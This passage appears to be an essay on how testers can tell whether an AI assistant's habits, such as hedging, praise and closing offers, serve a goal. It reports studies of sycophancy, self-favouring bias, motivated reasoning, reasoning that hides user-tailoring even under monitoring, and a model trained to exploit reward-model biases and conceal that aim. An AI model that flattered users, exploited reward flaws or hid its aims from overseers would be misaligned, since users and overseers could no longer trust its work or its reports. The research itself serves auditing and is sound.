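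A promised gain can also work as an instruction. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, mathematics problems with a promise of credit either for hedging when uncertain or for confident and concise answers. The model hedged in three or four of 24 answers under the first promise and in one of 24 under the second. These numbers are too small to prove much, and even a large difference might only mean that the promise worked as an instruction.

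Any added sentence might change a reply, whatever its content. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) therefore places every added sentence at the same point in the prompt. Some sentences change the stakes of a task scored in "Tokens", for instance by saying that Tokens convert to computing credits for the model or that Tokens have no use. Others are true but irrelevant. If the irrelevant sentences change the model's behaviour as much as the sentences about stakes do, the stakes do not explain the change.

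Järviniemi and colleagues came closest to testing the definition of a goal-directed choice. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. Over more than 600,000 runs with 23 models, they varied six features that should matter to a model acting strategically and six that need not, such as the date. The two sets of features explained the behaviour about equally well. Whether the act would achieve its result had only a small effect. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, but they had described this feature more subtly than some others and do not know whether the models believed what they were told about it.

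A conflict between the model's goals and people's had a much larger effect, but part of that effect may have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email when there was such a conflict. In the transcripts, they asked the user for clarification, which is a sensible response to a tense situation.

The choice of scenarios can create a false result too. Suppose a tester rewrites a prompt until the assistant produces a teaser, then adds that the chat is about to close, and the teaser disappears. The original prompt may have worked partly by luck, so almost any change would make teasers less common. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They reduced the risk by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of features, so that the adjustments wouldn't favor any one combination.

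### Changing what the listener knows

A speaker who wants to inform someone has less reason to speak if the listener already knows. *Great ape gestures* describes chimpanzees that saw researchers reveal a realistic model snake. The chimpanzees aimed their warning calls at allies who had been absent when the snake moved and so probably did not know about it.

To test why an assistant warns that its information may be out of date, the user can mention having checked an official source that morning. If the warning is meant to inform, it should become rarer. If it is meant to avoid blame, it may remain, because the answer could still be wrong. A habitual warning would also remain, so a warning that persists can count against an aim to inform, but it doesn't show whether the cause is self-protection or habit.

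A habit can also respond to the listener. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* notes that an animal may have learned to signal only when it can see a face, without any idea of what the other animal knows. Similarly, an assistant trained on examples in which experts received fewer warnings may drop warnings for anyone who writes like an expert.

A tester can try to separate praise triggered by a learned cue from praise chosen for its expected effect by changing a prompt's meaning while keeping nearly all its words. If the prompt says "A program will discard everything except the last line", the user won't see praise at the start of a reply, but if "discard" is changed to "display", they will. The tester should also express each of these meanings in several unrelated ways. An assistant that praises users to please them should respond to all the wordings,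 while a learned cue is more likely to work with some and fail with others. This is still not conclusive, because training can teach broad cues as well as narrow ones.

### Blocking the behaviour, satisfying the aim and adding a cost

*Thirty years of great ape gestures* describes how researchers first identified intentional signals in chimpanzees. They looked for acts that an animal repeated until it got a particular response. They also noticed that chimpanzees could use different acts for one purpose and one act for different purposes.

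Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication*, tested both ideas on 17 elephants in Zimbabwe. Each elephant saw a tray of apples and an empty tray, both out of reach, with a person standing between them. After 40 seconds, the person gave the elephant all the apples, one apple or the empty tray, then waited another 40 seconds. Elephants that received the empty tray were more likely to try new gestures than those that received all the apples, as one would expect if the first gestures had been a means to an end.

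The equivalent test for an assistant is to forbid the usual behaviour and look for a substitute. If a user bans closing offers and the replies start to leave out a step the user will need, that is some evidence that the offers had a purpose, such as prolonging the conversation. But a replacement such as "Let me know if you'd like more" may only be the next most probable ending. A convincing substitute differs in form from the banned behaviour but has the same effect. It should also appear more often than substitutes do when the tester bans a habit that nobody suspects of having a purpose, such as using em dashes. Finding no substitute is only weak evidence against a goal, because the assistant may have no other means of pursuing it or may take the ban as a wish to end the conversation.

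The elephant study also shows that testing a behavior by satisfying its apparent aim can give a confusing result. The elephants gestured more after getting one apple than after getting all of them, as Eleuteri and colleagues had predicted. But they gestured no more after getting the empty tray than after getting all the apples. They may have given up, which would look the same in this test as having what they wanted.

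Tests of assistants have a similar problem. If an assistant stops making offers after a user promises more questions, it may have achieved its aim, or the promise may have made an offer sound out of place. If the offers continue, the assistant may be aiming for more than three further messages. Repetition is an especially poor sign of persistence in language models, since a model can get stuck in a loop where each repetition makes the next more likely.

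*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a game in which every choice cost one cent and could earn coins. After 200 rounds, players learned that the container for one type of coin was full, so further coins of that type were worthless. Someone pursuing money would stop choosing in rounds that offered that coin, while someone acting from habit would keep paying. The other coins kept their value and still cost one cent to pursue, so comparing the rounds showed whether players had responded to the lost value or had just become reluctant to pay.

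If a tester tells an assistant that every hedge loses a point, the assistant will probably hedge less even if hedging is a habit, because the announcement amounts to a request. A better test applies the same penalty in conversations where hedging could serve the suspected goal and in others where it could not. If the assistant hedges to serve that goal, its hedges should persist mainly where they are useful, but if it hedges out of habit, they should drop by a similar amount in both kinds of conversation.

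Even established tests can classify a habit as purposeful. In one such test, researchers make an action prevent the reward it used to produce, and expect the action to continue if it is a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test does not detect habits in people. Researchers should therefore first try a new test for assistants on a known habit, such as one deliberately trained into a small model.

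### An invented example: hedging about the maker's products

Suppose an assistant hedges in 60% of 200 answers about its maker's products but in only 30% of its answers overall. It may be protecting the company, or it may hedge just as much about anyone's products, because questions about products often concern prices, versions and features that change.

The tester therefore writes 200 matched questions about rival products, replacing only the names and details. The assistant hedges in 57% of these answers. The gap is now 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

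$$s = 100\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{200}} \approx 4.9$$

The 95% interval is 3 plus or minus 1.96 times 4.9, or about −7 to +13 points. It includes zero, but this alone does not show that there is no protective aim. How strongly the result counts against such an aim depends on the gap the aim predicts. If $d$ is that gap, the data favour a gap of zero over a gap of $d$ by a factor of approximately

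$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(3-d)^2 - 3^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

For an aim that predicts a gap of 20 points, the factor is about 320, so someone who had thought this aim ten times as likely as no aim should now think no aim about 32 times as likely as this one. For an aim that predicts 5 points, the factor is 0.9, so the data favour the aim only slightly. If there were really no gap, the tester would need about 1,200 questions of each kind before the data would typically favour zero over 5 points by 20 to 1.

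The comparison also tests only one goal. An assistant would hedge equally about both companies if it wanted to avoid blame for any wrong product information, or if its system prompt told it to be careful about products.

A clear gap would not have proved a protective aim either. Finke and Casper (2026) ran such an experiment in *Corporate Loyalty*. They used 25 prompt templates to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable the replies were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to treat their own company's controversies more favourably. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15.

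Finke and Casper write that some models "seem to pursue the goal" of protecting their companies' reputations, but their experiment varied which company the story was about and did not vary what a favourable reply could achieve. They leave open whether developers intended the bias, caused it by accident, or had no direct part in it. For example, training a model on its company's own account of disputes could make it repeat that account to anyone.

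Another useful test is to change which company the assistant is told made it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match company names with pleasant and unpleasant words. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers. When the prompt identified it as Google's Gemini, the figure fell to 10%. In other trials, models told that they were a fictional chatbot called "Kingo" favoured its fictional maker.

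The preference must depend on the identity in the prompt, because a real loyalty to OpenAI would not change so easily. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, since telling them to be unbiased barely reduced the preference. But a learned association between "you" and pleasant words would produce the same results without any expectation that the answers would benefit anyone. If the hedging gap changed with the identity the assistant was given, the tester could rule out unfamiliar products as the cause but would still have to vary what hedging could achieve.

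### Formulas for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^*(D \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

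Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $U$ scores outcomes according to the suspected goal, $D$ is a decision, $s$ is what the system observes before making it, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The predictor $\pi^*$ is a hypothetical policy that pursues the goal with a given level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the level that best predicts $\pi$.

The standard example is a mouse that can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.500$. For random choice it is $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.193. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.693, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues explain that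 the score is an amount of evidence. Twenty moves by the first mouse would typically favour the goal over random choice by $e^{20 \times 0.193}$, or about 47 to 1.

However, random choice is the wrong baseline for testing a verbal habit. If an assistant opens 80% of its replies with praise, and praise always pleases the user, its MEG for pleasing users is 0.19, the same as the mouse's, even if it praises by rote. Suppose instead that praise annoys half of the users and the assistant can tell which half. If it still praises 80% of the time in both groups, it pleases users no more often than chance, and its MEG falls to zero. If it praised 80% of the users who like praise and 20% of those who don't, its MEG would stay at 0.19. MEG can separate habit from purpose only in situations where the two would lead to different behaviour, so the behavioural tests have to come first.

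Skill can also distort such scores, since a system that fails may be incapable rather than unmotivated. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is the average result of the model itself, of random choices, or of the model making full use of its abilities. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an imprecise tool. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 17 cm and its best possible towers 18 cm, the model would score 2/3. Everitt and colleagues estimated the best possible result by testing each skill separately, including how accurately the model could measure one block when that was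 its whole task.

Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of a full score. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests the score reflects something stable about them.

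Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score may not reflect a lack of motivation. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their output short, and a habit of brevity would lower the score just as a competing goal would.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes drawn in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it was not just following a habit of moving in certain directions. When it needed a key to unlock a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

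Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The model was therefore pursuing the goal in its prompt but sometimes acting on an association that did not serve that goal.

They also reconstructed the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. About 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Changing the activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is uncertain whether the model uses these maps to choose them.

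### Why the scores transfer poorly to conversation

In a maze or a block task, the researcher sets the goal, can list the possible moves and knows which result is best. In a conversation, the goal itself is in dispute. Nobody can calculate which reply would best gain approval, and the result that matters is partly in the user's mind. A random reply would be a string of unrelated tokens, so even the most mechanical stock phrase is far from random.

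The score has to concern an effect beyond the text, such as whether the user writes again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if "producing exactly this output" counts as a goal, any fully predictable system gets the maximum score for producing its own output. But if the tester picks the wrong effect, a system with a strong goal can score close to zero.

Easy goals are also hard to detect. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated world, perfect behaviour scored as less goal-directed, because success was weaker evidence of trying. Most users are content with any polite and correct reply, so pleasing them may be a very easy goal.

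Users also have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. To predict one mouse, an observer has to know what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. A conversation has the same structure, because a user who suspects flattery may discount it, and an assistant that expected this might flatter less. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, because a score measures only how well a chosen model fits a system.

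Even so, two descriptions written down in advance can be compared fairly. The hedging example needs no universal scale because it compares a protective aim of a stated size with equal hedging about both companies. The factor of 320 applies only to those two descriptions.

### Wording the result

| Finding | When the evidence permits it | Wording for the hedging example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact supported | The behaviour stays the same where the goal predicts a clear change, the model has demonstrably registered the difference, and there is separate evidence that training produced the habit | "The assistant hedges about equally on all companies' products, which counts strongly against a protective aim worth 20 points." |
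| Undetermined | The data fit both descriptions, or a cue or instruction could explain the change | "The data cannot distinguish a protective aim worth 5 points from none." |
| Purpose supported | The behaviour follows the expected effect across several kinds of test and unrelated wordings, while irrelevant changes leave it alone | "The assistant hedges where hedging would protect its maker and stops where it would not." |

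The invented data justify the first two sentences but not yet the label "artifact supported", because an instruction in the system prompt could also produce equal hedging. Testing the model without that prompt, or comparing it with an earlier checkpoint, would help identify the source of the hedging. Finke and Casper's results establish a bias in four companies' models but not its purpose.

A finding of "purpose supported" should rest on more than one kind of test. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* recommends this for animals, since arousal or simple learning can explain almost any single result. The finding should also name the goal and the situations tested so that someone can check it, as in "The assistant uses closing offers to get another message in these chats." Saying "the assistant craves attention" would add a feeling and a range of other behaviour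 that none of these tests measured.

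## What the assistant's explanations and internal workings can show

Asking an assistant for its reasons is quicker than testing a habit across many replies. In a 2026 column for Mint, an Indian newspaper, Mala Bhargava asked ChatGPT why it was so fond of "quiet" and "calmly". ChatGPT denied any attachment to particular words but described a "gravitational pull towards certain tone markers" in reflective writing. It said that language models optimise for replies that seem unthreatening and thoughtful, and that such words successfully set this tone "across millions of interactions".

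The answer is fluent and may be right, since training can favour a word in roughly this way. But nothing in the exchange suggests that ChatGPT had counted its own words or had access to how training had scored them, and OpenAI needed that kind of evidence to trace the goblins. A model trained on enough text about chatbots could write the same paragraph without any information about its own case. The claim that reflective topics bring out "quiet" can be checked, because the word should then be rarer in replies about tax law.

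Bhargava also opened a new chat with Gemini and typed only "I like that!" Gemini replied that it was glad to have hit the mark and offered to expand on what they had just discussed, although they had discussed nothing. When Bhargava accepted, it wrote several pages of analysis, which shows that an assistant can give a confident account of something that doesn't exist.

### Claude's account of its arithmetic

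Researchers at Anthropic have compared an assistant's explanation with the computation it was supposed to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out how the features influenced one another. The model estimated that the sum was near 92 and, in parallel, used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

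When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found the same features behind the answer in this exchange as when Claude was given only the sum, so it had not switched to the schoolbook method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Stylistic habits could work similarly. A model might use the word "quiet" because training favoured replies containing it, but explain the choice in terms borrowed from essays on style.

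The evidence about how the model adds is fairly strong, because changing the features changed the model's output. In one test, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, which required adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for that sum with one for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, they found the features in a simplified replacement for the model, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A model that misdescribes its arithmetic could still be right about other things it does.

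### How well models predict their own behaviour

A self-description is useful if it predicts what the model will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether self-descriptions do this, using nine models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. For sycophancy, they measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

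| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself, from a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
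| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have had a rough idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities. Recent large models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller ones did, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. The test is less informative for behaviour that hardly differs between models, because there is then little specific to each model for it to know.

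Asking models about "you" also made their answers more flattering to themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. One Llama model wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user on any subject. An assistant's assurance that it would never flatter anyone is therefore poor evidence, and asking how often assistants in general flatter people may get a more candid answer.

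An assistant's admissions about its own behaviour are no more trustworthy than its denials. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed the age of writers, then explained their mistakes after learning the real ages. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of how the model made its judgement. Likewise, an assistant that confesses to flattery when a user accuses it may only be giving the sort of reply that usually follows an accusation.

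Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested models' explanations of their flattery more directly. They gave models online posts about personal disputes and asked if the writer was at fault. They ran each prompt with and without the user's own opinion, and found 150 cases for each model in which the opinion had made the verdict much more likely. When asked afterwards why it had reached its verdict, Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion in about 1% of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B named it in practically none.

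An outside observer, Claude Opus 4.8, did no better overall. The researchers showed it the same exchanges, along with 150 in which the model would have given the same verdict without the user's opinion. Opus attributed every verdict to that opinion, so it was right about all the cases of real influence and wrong about all the others, which is the same accuracy as guessing. A reader who attributes every agreeable verdict to flattery makes the same mistake.

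Some studies are more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices by giving particular weights to the attributes of each option. The trained model could report those weights with meaningful accuracy. GPT-4o's reports before this training were almost unrelated to the weights, so the trained model was not just guessing what a sensible person would value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations helped another model predict how the explaining models would answer altered questions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when untrained models explained unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. They suspect the results differ because the favourable study used decisions about structured data, such as medical records.

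Blandfort and Pawar suggest that habits might be especially hard for a model to report because a habit's frequency over thousands of conversations depends on how the parameters respond to different prompts, and may not be represented in any single computation. A property of the current answer, by contrast, may be represented while the model produces it. If so, an assistant could not tell by introspection how often it writes "quiet", just as a person could not feel how often they say "actually".

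### Reports about internal states

A model that doesn't know its habits might still be able to notice what is happening inside it during one reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's internal state, then asking the model if it noticed an unusual thought. To count as introspection, a report had to be accurate, depend on the internal state, and come from recognising that state internally, not from inferring it from words the model had already written. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

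In another of these experiments, Lindsey put an unrelated word, "bread", into Claude's reply. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, as a real report of an intention should. The result also means that a model can claim an intention that someone else planted.

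Critics think simpler processes may explain some of these successes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept and nobody altered its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They may have detected only that something was odd. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on the Claude model, which might distinguish the cases better.

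Some internal disturbances are also easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence was affected. The trained base model was right 90% of the time in the best setting. But a simple classifier reading the activity of an untrained network with random parameters was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Finding such a disturbance therefore does not require a general ability to inspect one's own reasoning.

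*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that models process information about their internal state before they answer, and favours interpreting this as limited, functional introspection. None of these experiments asked a model why it had added a caveat or a closing offer. A model's ability to detect a strong artificial disturbance does not show that it can identify the cause of an ordinary phrase.

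### What written reasoning can add

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. This reasoning can be better evidence than a later explanation because the model can use it to produce the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Praise and closing offers require little working out, so an assistant could produce them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

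Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning could be accurate on one problem and misleading on another. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64, as it said. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but claimed to have used a calculator and apparently guessed. When a user asked it to multiply that cosine by 5 and said they had got 4, Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Its steps appeared to derive the user's answer, but it had worked backward from that answer.

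This looks like an attempt to please the user, and the researchers call it motivated reasoning. But they could not trace why the model attended to the user's answer. It could have been trying to agree, or following a habit of using any number that looked like a hint.

Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt instructing Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning mentioned that the programme was a big hit. When the researchers moved the programme from first on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. Its position affected the choice far more than its fame did, but the reasoning had not mentioned position.

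People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares such findings with 1970s experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. The survey also reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but acknowledged them in their reasoning less than half the time.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured whether models' reasoning reveals a decision to tailor an answer to the user. They asked 15 open models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's preferences. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool that the assistant had apparently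 used. The share of all answers that follow the preference without any such decision in the reasoning is

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR}\,(1-\text{VCR})$$

Here UAR is the unverbalised adoption rate, CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers in which the assistant states in its reasoning that it decided to follow the preference. If half of all answers follow the preference and the assistant states that decision in 80% of those, then 10% of all answers follow the preference without the assistant stating that decision. If it states the decision in only 20% of those, UAR is 40%.

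In every model, the reasoning was less likely to state the decision when the model had to infer the preference, and when the information came from a tool instead of the user's message. The average gap between the two sources was 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 and 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. An assistant may therefore reveal less about how it adjusts to a user when it learns about them from their emails than when they tell it directly.

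Some answers may match the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the preference had no influence for the reasoning to mention. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. The exact rates also depend on which AI judge evaluates the reasoning, though the main differences also appeared with a second judge.

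A plan to influence the reader, written in an assistant's reasoning, is strong evidence that the assistant has that aim. Suppose an assistant that aims to keep users talking writes down such a plan in 40% of examples of its reasoning, and an assistant without the aim writes something similar in 2%. Seeing the plan in one example then multiplies the odds that the assistant has the aim by 20, while not seeing it multiplies them by only about 0.6. Reading many more examples without the plan may add little, because whatever kept the plan out of one could keep it out of all of them.

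The wording of a plan can be a habit. If training has made "I should keep this engaging" a stock line that appears in 30% of reasoning even when the assistant has no such aim, seeing it multiplies the odds that the assistant has the aim by only 1.3. The line is better evidence if it disappears when the conversation cannot continue, and if replies that follow it differ from replies that don't.

### Several quirks with one aim

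Someone who knows how easily training produces odd habits may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real aim as a collection of quirks. Researchers trained one model to pursue a single hidden aim. It named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, followed a requested poem with a rhyme about having written it, and ended a list of law schools by reminding the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. These habits have no obvious connection, and each looks like a harmless accident.

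Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the model's internal activity, describe how Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained it for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks's team first trained it on text about a fictional Oxford study that listed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and kept others back as a test. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so that it would keep its motives secret.

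During this training, the model became more likely to exploit both the biases it had practised on and those it had only read about, including the supposed preference for rhymes about the poem itself. It even exploited biases that it first encountered in a prompt.

Separate habits would not explain this well. Practice at adding chocolate to recipes should not make a model add verses to poems, because the two behaviours share no wording or subject. But the model had read that reward models liked both, so its behaviour depended on information about what a reply would achieve, as a goal-directed choice does. The new biases are especially good evidence, because the model could not have practised exploiting biases it had never encountered. The word "goblin" also spread in OpenAI's models beyond the setting where it was rewarded, but its uses showed no sign of a shared purpose.

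One could still argue that the model had learned a very broad habit of doing whatever it reads that reward models rate highly, without expecting to gain anything by it. Telling the model that developers had corrected one of the biases would help to distinguish such a habit from seeking a high score. If the model was seeking a high score, it should stop exploiting that bias and continue exploiting the others.

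The model's internal activity supports the idea of a common cause. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases from the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations with an assistant, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. The aim had apparently become part of the Assistant character, much as the persona selection model would suggest.

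When the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%. After the list of law schools, the share of the model's continuations that recommended calling 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that recommended voting fell from 56% to zero. The same small group of features therefore contributed to behaviours that a user would have had little reason to connect.

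Chocolate was partly an exception. The model had practised this behaviour directly, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came from cooking features that did not depend on the biases. Training had apparently built a simple habit alongside the aim. The aim still mattered, since suppressing the bias features changed the soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. A behaviour can have both causes, so a tester who found that chocolate persisted where it brought no reward might wrongly conclude that the model had no aim.

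If several quirks seem to serve one purpose, a tester can therefore check whether that purpose predicts another quirk that nobody has yet noticed.

### From built models to ordinary assistants

The hidden-aim model shows that training can produce an aim whose effects look like unrelated quirks. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because the researchers set out to produce such an aim. They gave the model a list of biases, rewarded it for exploiting them and discouraged it from admitting this. Ordinary training isn't designed to do these things, but it has some similarities. Real reward models have biases, for example toward jargon and vagueness, and published research describing these biases can end up in later models' training data.

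Anthropic reports that the model was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked directly, so asking would have been a poor way to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested other methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied passages for the model under investigation to continue outside the usual chat format.

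Through conversation alone, the investigator could reliably detect behaviours that showed up in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It could see these behaviours directly, so it didn't need a confession. AuditBench did not test whether the investigator could also work out why a model behaved as it did.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had built each model. With the best tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts if the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less if the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if that model had also received the stronger training against confessing. A high success rate on one kind of purpose-built model is therefore weak evidence that the tool would work on an assistant whose habits came from ordinary training.

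Karvonen and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. All three had helped investigators with deliberately built models, but none helped an AI predict how naturally occurring behaviour would change when someone edited the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

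Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a quirk added by narrow training stands out because it introduces ideas absent from the prompt. An ordinary habit may be a response to something already in the prompt, in which case there would be no unusual idea to find. Lindsey and colleagues also knew which fictional study to look for inside the hidden-aim model. Someone investigating an ordinary assistant's closing offers would have no such clue, and would first have to vary the prompts to find out what the offers depend on.
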